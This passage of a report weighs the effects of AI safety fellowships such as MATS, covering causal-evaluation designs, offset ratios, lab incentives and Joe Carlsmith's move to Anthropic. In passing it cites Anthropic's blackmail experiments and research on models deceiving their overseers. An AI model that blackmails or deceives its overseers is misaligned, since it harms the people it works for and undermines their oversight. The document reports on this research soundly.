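The most convincing way to estimate a program's effect would be to compare people it admitted with similar people it didn't admit. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for any of these programs. Several fellowship leaders told Christopher Clay they would like to know their program's effect, and he was still looking for a way to measure it.

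MATS has suitable data. For summer 2026, its mentors ranked 189 applicants, of whom 126 got offers and 63 were put on a waitlist. Within each stream, the last person to get an offer and the first to miss out were probably much alike, especially since applications predict later performance so poorly. Researchers could look up everyone two years later in public records rather than use a survey, which successful people would be more likely to answer. If 60 percent of those just above the cutoff and 50 percent of those just below it had safety jobs, the offer would have raised the chance of having one by about 10 percentage points.

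One cohort would be too small for a precise answer. Even with all 189 people included and about half of each group in safety jobs, the margin of error on the difference would be around plus or minus 15 percentage points. Pooling three cohorts of that size would reduce it to about 9. Comparing only people close to the line would make the groups more alike but widen the margin.

The groups would also mix, because some people turn down offers, someone from the waitlist may take their place, and others get in later. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about a quarter of applicants for summer 2026 had applied before, and mentors ranked 15.2 percent of them, compared with 6.2 percent of first-time applicants. An applicant who narrowly missed a place might go to Astra or Anthropic instead.

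Researchers can deal with this by analyzing everyone in their original group, whatever they did next. Suppose 85 percent of people with an offer eventually do MATS, compared with 25 percent of those without one, and the share who get safety jobs is 12 percentage points higher in the first group. The offer changed whether 60 percent of people took part, so taking part raised those people's chance of getting a safety job by an average of 12 ÷ 0.60 = 20 percentage points. The calculation assumes that an offer helps only by getting someone into MATS. It compares MATS with whatever else those people would have done, including other fellowships, which is the comparison a funder needs.

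A lottery would be better still. If MATS couldn't rank 40 applicants for its last 20 places, it could draw names, and any lasting difference between those picked and those not picked would come from the program or from chance. MATS would lose little by drawing lots if its choice among those 40 is mostly guesswork.

The same study could help separate teaching from the other explanations. Independent graders could set both groups the same research task before and after the program, without knowing who had taken part. If fellows improved no more than the other group but still got more jobs, the more likely cause would be references and introductions.

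When a fellow takes a job that someone on the waitlist would otherwise have got, the fellows gain a job and the waitlist group loses one, so the gap between the groups grows even though the number of safety researchers stays the same. To correct for this displacement, researchers would need the labs' hiring records, showing who was next in line for each job and whether the lab would otherwise have left it empty.

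## Whether supplying frontier labs with safety researchers does good

Even a perfect count of the careers these programs changed wouldn't show whether the changes were good. A fellowship could add 20 people to a lab's safety teams and still make a catastrophe more likely, if their work mainly helped the lab build dangerous systems sooner.

The question came up in 2024, after MATS fellows listed Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI as the employers they most wanted to meet. Akash, a commenter who works in AI policy, suspected that most fellows would do more good at a government AI safety institute, the evaluator METR or a new organization. Neel Nanda replied that the labs' alignment teams were a reasonable place to go. He admitted that he was biased because he works at Google DeepMind, and agreed that sending fellows to capabilities teams would be bad.

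### Access to frontier models

Nanda thinks it is extremely important that whoever builds artificial general intelligence has a world-class alignment team. Outsiders can publish advice but can't change how a lab trains its models. He also argues that some research needs direct access to frontier models, and gives the example of oversight, which generally takes a lot of computing power too.

Safety staff at a lab may also have better experimental infrastructure, stronger collaborators and more contact with the people who have to follow a safety policy, according to 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). Some safety work, such as protecting a trained model from theft, happens mostly inside the company.

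The programs' record suggests that access to a lab matters less for doing safety research than for putting it to use. Anthropic's fellows discovered subliminal learning in a program that relies mainly on open-source models and public interfaces, but Arthur Conmy could help add probes to Gemini only because he worked at Google DeepMind. This weakens the case for lab placement, because fellowships are a better route to research jobs than to jobs putting safety methods into products.

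Joe Rogero of MIRI tells software engineers never to work at a frontier lab. In *Several promising software engineers have asked me* (2025), he credits Anthropic and DeepMind with landmark alignment research and says he would like more of it, all else equal. But he argues that labs put far more effort into making models powerful, that none has a workable plan for aligning AI smarter than people, and that one more researcher is unlikely to change this. A researcher who did find something important might also have agreed not to take it outside the company.

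In late 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, the organization behind LessWrong, doubted that progress on safety would be any different if the labs' applied safety researchers had never worked there. He thought Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was about as aligned as Anthropic's models and about as likely to be safe if scaled up to superintelligence. The comparison is weak evidence that the labs' research was useless, because one lab can copy methods that another has published. It is better evidence that a lab can get a fairly well-behaved model today without doing most of the research itself.

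### Labs as a place to learn

Nanda's other main argument was that MATS fellows, most of whom are early in their research careers, would probably learn technical skills, especially engineering, faster on a lab's alignment team than elsewhere. He was skeptical of inexperienced researchers starting organizations, because he thought that making one succeed was very hard and that more experience made it much easier.

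Rogero used to believe that labs were the best place to learn, until a coworker pointed out how high the hiring bar was. He now argues that anyone who can get a machine learning research job at a frontier lab can probably already do good research elsewhere. He also describes the labs as poor places to learn, with high turnover and few opportunities for direct mentorship.

MATS's interviews with employers give each of them some support. Teams wanted juniors who needed little supervision, which fits Rogero's description. But fellows lacked practice with large codebases, and a big lab is one of the few places where they can get it. Labs probably teach engineering well, but mainly to people who can already work independently.

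A fellow who plans to learn at a lab for two years and then move to a watchdog may find the move harder than expected. 80,000 Hours notes that until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it. Governments and independent evaluators may also be wary of hiring someone who still has a financial stake in a lab. High pay that rises with tenure can keep people in a job after they think they should leave.

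### The offset ratio

Some people who train in these programs go into capabilities work. Ryan Kidd argued on behalf of MATS in 2023 that the programs' benefits easily outweighed this harm. He estimated that one more median fellow working on safety was worth 5 to 10 more median capabilities researchers. He reasoned that most capabilities researchers do "pointless stuff like image generation" and that safety has more easy gains left. Even if each cohort produced one to five capabilities researchers, which he thought very unlikely, he expected the good done by the other fellows to far outweigh the harm.

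Let k be the number of capabilities researchers that one safety researcher offsets. According to the career data cited in 2026, MATS alumni hold eight safety jobs for each capabilities job. The net effect of nine such alumni, measured in capabilities researchers offset, is:

8k − 1

If one safety researcher makes up for 5 capabilities researchers (k = 5), the balance for MATS is 39, and if k is 10, it is 79. The balance is positive as long as fewer than eight safety researchers are enough to make up for one capabilities researcher (k > 1/8).

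In the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, the commenter who cited the 8 to 1 figure, probably Kidd, now puts k at about 100 but says 10 isn't crazy. At k = 100, the balance is 799. The estimate of k has risen at least tenfold since 2023, but the commenter doesn't explain why, and neither estimate is based on measurement.

Another commenter in that discussion used made-up numbers to show how k could be around 10. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 people to each group. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers improves from 10:1 to 7:1. If percentage growth is what matters, one recruit adds 0.1 percent to the safety group or 0.01 percent to the capabilities group, so k is 10.

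This explains well why scarcity matters, but a higher ratio of safety research to capabilities research doesn't guarantee less risk. In the example, capabilities research has grown by 5 percent, so dangerous systems may arrive sooner. Whether a 50 percent increase in safety research makes up for that depends on how useful the research is, which the head count doesn't measure.

The calculation also credits MATS with every alumnus's career, although some alumni would have had the same job without it. On the harsh assumption that MATS caused only a fifth of the safety careers but all of the capabilities careers, the balance becomes 1.6k − 1, which is positive when k is more than 0.625. Every value of k that Kidd has proposed is higher than that, so the conclusion still holds.

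A bigger weakness is that k describes the median researcher, while a few unusual people may do most of the good or harm. One commenter argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were, loosely speaking, a result of earlier efforts to recruit people worried about AI, and that those efforts have probably been strongly harmful to date if the labs are counted. Habryka replied that anyone who counts harms that broadly has to count benefits as broadly, including a community with a long public record of taking AI risk seriously. He still found it plausible that the net effect was negative.

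Asya Bergal, who wrote the essay, was persuaded by Habryka's reasoning about the benefits. She thinks that without this movement, the world would face the same risks with less understanding of them and not much more time to prepare. She also expects today's programs to speed up AI much less than any earlier ones did, because so much money and interest now come from people outside the movement.

### When safety research speeds up AI

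Critics can accept the 8 to 1 ratio and still reject the conclusion if they think safety work at a lab does harm. Their usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers developed it partly to make models follow instructions, and it also turned language models into chatbots that companies could sell.

Rogero also worries that interpretability could reveal ways to make models more efficient, and that developers can use tests for dangerous capabilities as targets to improve on. He thinks most of the labs' safety work "enables or excuses continued scaling" without solving the hard problems of alignment. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* similarly argues that alignment methods help companies turn models into products, and that research on a dangerous capability can give colleagues the idea of building it.

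80,000 Hours acknowledges that alignment research can speed up AI, since a system that does what people want is more useful and attracts more investment. It guesses that much of this research still reduces risk on balance, but says it is very controversial which research does. That level of confidence seems right. A job title is therefore a poor guide to whether someone's work reduces risk. Someone studying whether models deceive their overseers and someone making a chatbot more dependable for customers may both work on alignment, but the second project has a much more direct commercial use.

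The offset formula can show how much harm a critic has to believe in. Suppose, for illustration, that four of the eight safety alumni work at labs and each does as much harm as c capabilities researchers, while the other four each offset k. The balance is then:

4k − 4c − 1

With k at 5, this becomes negative only when c is more than 4.75, so MATS as a whole would do harm only if each safety researcher at a lab did nearly as much damage as five capabilities researchers. But the lab placements alone would do harm if c were above zero. A critic could therefore think that MATS does good overall and still want it to stop sending people to labs. Anthropic's fellowship would have less good from other placements to offset such harm, because over a third of its past fellows joined the company's safety staff.

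Some people argue that a lab would fill the job anyway, so one person's choice hardly matters. If that is true, it weakens the case for placing safety researchers as much as the case against, because other candidates would have done the useful work too. 80,000 Hours doesn't find the argument convincing. A lab generally hires the candidate it expects to do the job best, so the next choice would probably have had less effect, good or bad.

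### Incentives inside the labs

In comments under *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Habryka said he would judge a training program mainly by the incentives people face afterward. His short test is whether a program is "largely funneling people into places" that reward building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, or into positions where the main incentive is to help others accurately understand what is happening with AI. He didn't mean this as a complete rule, but he was confident that some programs are predictably very good for the world and others predictably very bad.

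An 8 to 1 ratio in favor of safety jobs fails this test because someone on a lab's alignment team still depends on a company that profits from more powerful models. The lab-run programs do worst on it. OpenAI designed its Residency as a route into the company, and Anthropic looked for people interested in working there when it selected fellows in early 2026. MATS alumni go to both labs and independent organizations, but without a breakdown by employer, nobody outside MATS can tell which is more common.

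The test may be too strict, because it assumes a lab's incentives determine what each employee does. A safety researcher can publish evidence that her own company's models are dangerous, as Anthropic's staff did with the blackmail experiments. But Rogero thinks institutional pressure distorts what employees think and say, as well as which projects they choose.

Kidd acknowledged in 2024 that the values of well-intentioned young researchers might drift at a lab, or that they might find it difficult to promote a safety culture or warn of danger. MATS was planning a workshop on the subject. He also pointed to the high marks that mentors gave fellows for commitment to reducing AI risk. Another commenter found this unconvincing because many of those mentors had themselves chosen to work at labs or closely with them.

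Insiders might at least warn the public. Rogero doubts that new recruits could do much of this, since labs are likely to keep the most sensitive information for senior staff, and a known whistleblower rarely gets a second chance. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources in reporting that many staff no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. Anonymous warnings like these are less risky for each person than open whistleblowing, though someone just out of a fellowship may not know enough to give one.

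### Diluted standards

Critics of rapid growth also feared that newcomers would defer to their mentors and make the field's thinking worse. In his 2023 reply for MATS, Kidd said fellows spent far more time with each other than with their mentors, and several had switched mentors when their interests changed. One month into the in-person program, fellows had to submit a plan naming the threat they were working on and explaining how their project would help. MATS invited speakers who disagreed with each other and told fellows to "download but don't defer" when they learned a mentor's view of the problem.

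Two years later, Habryka said the median participant had become steadily worse over the last few cohorts. He said half of the participants couldn't explain at the end of the program why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd called this incorrect. He replied that MATS had accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 percent in summer 2025, and that coding scores, placements and mentors' ratings showed a consistent rise in technical ability.

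A prestigious program attracts more people who mainly want a good line on their résumé, so its acceptance rate can fall even as its fellows care less about the problem. The ratings don't support Kidd much either, since the analysis of MATS's selection data found them roughly flat from cohort 6.0 onward. A participant in both cohorts 4.0 and 8.0 took a more moderate view. He thought quality had slipped a little at the top, although the earlier cohort had more very weak people. He had met fellows in 8.0 who had apparently never thought about existential risk, but he thought most of the cohort was very concerned about it.

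Kidd and Habryka partly disagree about what makes a good fellow. Kidd said mentors increasingly want people who can carry out research well, which he regards as a strength of the program. Habryka cares little about additional machine learning skill and expects large organizations to push training programs toward producing staff who carry out other people's plans. If Habryka is right, success at placing people in labs could lower the share of fellows who would question a lab's strategy.

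### Other uses for the same people

In his 2023 post, Kidd also addressed the complaint that MATS trained more people than the field could employ. He expected new organizations and funders to appear, and noted that three alumni had already started teams or organizations that hired others, including Apollo Research. He counted a return to academia or industry as a success if it led to more alignment work or to skills that would help someone get an alignment job later. That definition is generous, and the unemployed fellows from the spring 2024 extension show that some people did face a shortage of jobs. But it is reasonable to expect the number of jobs to grow when some trainees become employers.

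So it matters which employers get the extra people. Akash argued that labs need the help least, because they are popular and can pay much more than governments. Akash wanted MATS to add many more mentors in policy and technical governance, the study of how to make AI rules enforceable in practice. Kidd replied that MATS was short of such mentors. It had approached 25 researchers in the area before the next two programs and heard from seven more who were interested. MATS has since added more tracks, so the program is less geared toward lab placement than it was.

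In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal thinks many of the people who only just get hired by larger safety organizations, including onto Anthropic's safety teams, would do more good by founding or helping to lead groups that bring others into the field. If someone takes a little time to persuade an equally talented friend to spend a whole career on the problem, the two together do almost twice as much as one would alone.

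The argument depends on how easily people can recruit others that good, and Bergal's evidence that they can comes partly from her team's career surveys. She admits she has no rigorous way to compare recruiting with direct work, and her job is to fund recruiting. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research didn't know how many of these hires could do what she describes, but thought those who could should strongly consider it. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, wants researchers to spend more of their time recruiting and training others while continuing their own research. Lab researchers who mentor in MATS fit that description.

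Bergal's multiplier applies to harm as well as good, because someone who brings ten people into harmful jobs does more damage than someone who takes one such job. Her case for training programs therefore depends on where the new people end up, but in her essay she doesn't compare employers or argue that lab safety work does harm.

One commenter added that about half of the people who start studying AI safety in the next year may never catch up with AI's own research ability. If so, newcomers will contribute less as researchers, at labs or anywhere else. Another reply was that people often start doing useful work within a year, and that this problem will affect policy and communications work less than technical research.

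### Joe Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith led a team at Open Philanthropy that investigated how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it could be. He left for Anthropic in November 2025 despite serious doubts about what the company is doing, and explained why in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). He was going to help write the specification for Claude's character and behavior. He argues that even an AI that follows its instructions could cause a catastrophe if the instructions are bad, and he thought he was especially well placed to work on them. He also wanted direct experience of problems he had been writing about from a distance.

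Carlsmith believes that the technology frontier labs are building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He writes that a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company to try. He still thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because it is unusually likely to take useful steps that only a leading lab can take, such as sharing credible evidence of danger. He is less sure of this than he would like to be.

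But he doesn't think the decision depends on that judgment. A person can do good inside a harmful institution if their own work does more good than harm, and he gives Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez as examples of people at Anthropic whose choice to work there seems right to him. Both mentor newcomers, so their effect also includes what their former fellows go on to do.

Some critics would rather safety-minded people campaign from outside for limits on AI development. Carlsmith supports such limits, but thinks researchers also need to learn how to make AI safe, since many proposals for slowing down are meant to give them time to do so. He has less of an answer to the worry that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent, which could encourage groupthink and make people reluctant to criticize the company. He calls this a real concern and accepts that he is adding to the problem.

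He also worried that his move would look like an endorsement, and published his disagreements with Anthropic partly to prevent this. A year later, in *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026), signatories including the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl accused Anthropic of using "safety branding" to attract employees, investors and the public.

Carlsmith took precautions that few people straight out of a fellowship could match. He had already published his main views on AI, and before joining Anthropic he agreed with the company that he could write freely about anything except his work there, as long as he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He also planned to manage his finances so that he could leave comfortably. A new graduate whose first permanent job is at Anthropic can resolve to quit if the work turns out to be harmful, but has less savings and fewer people outside the company who would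 notice a change of mind.
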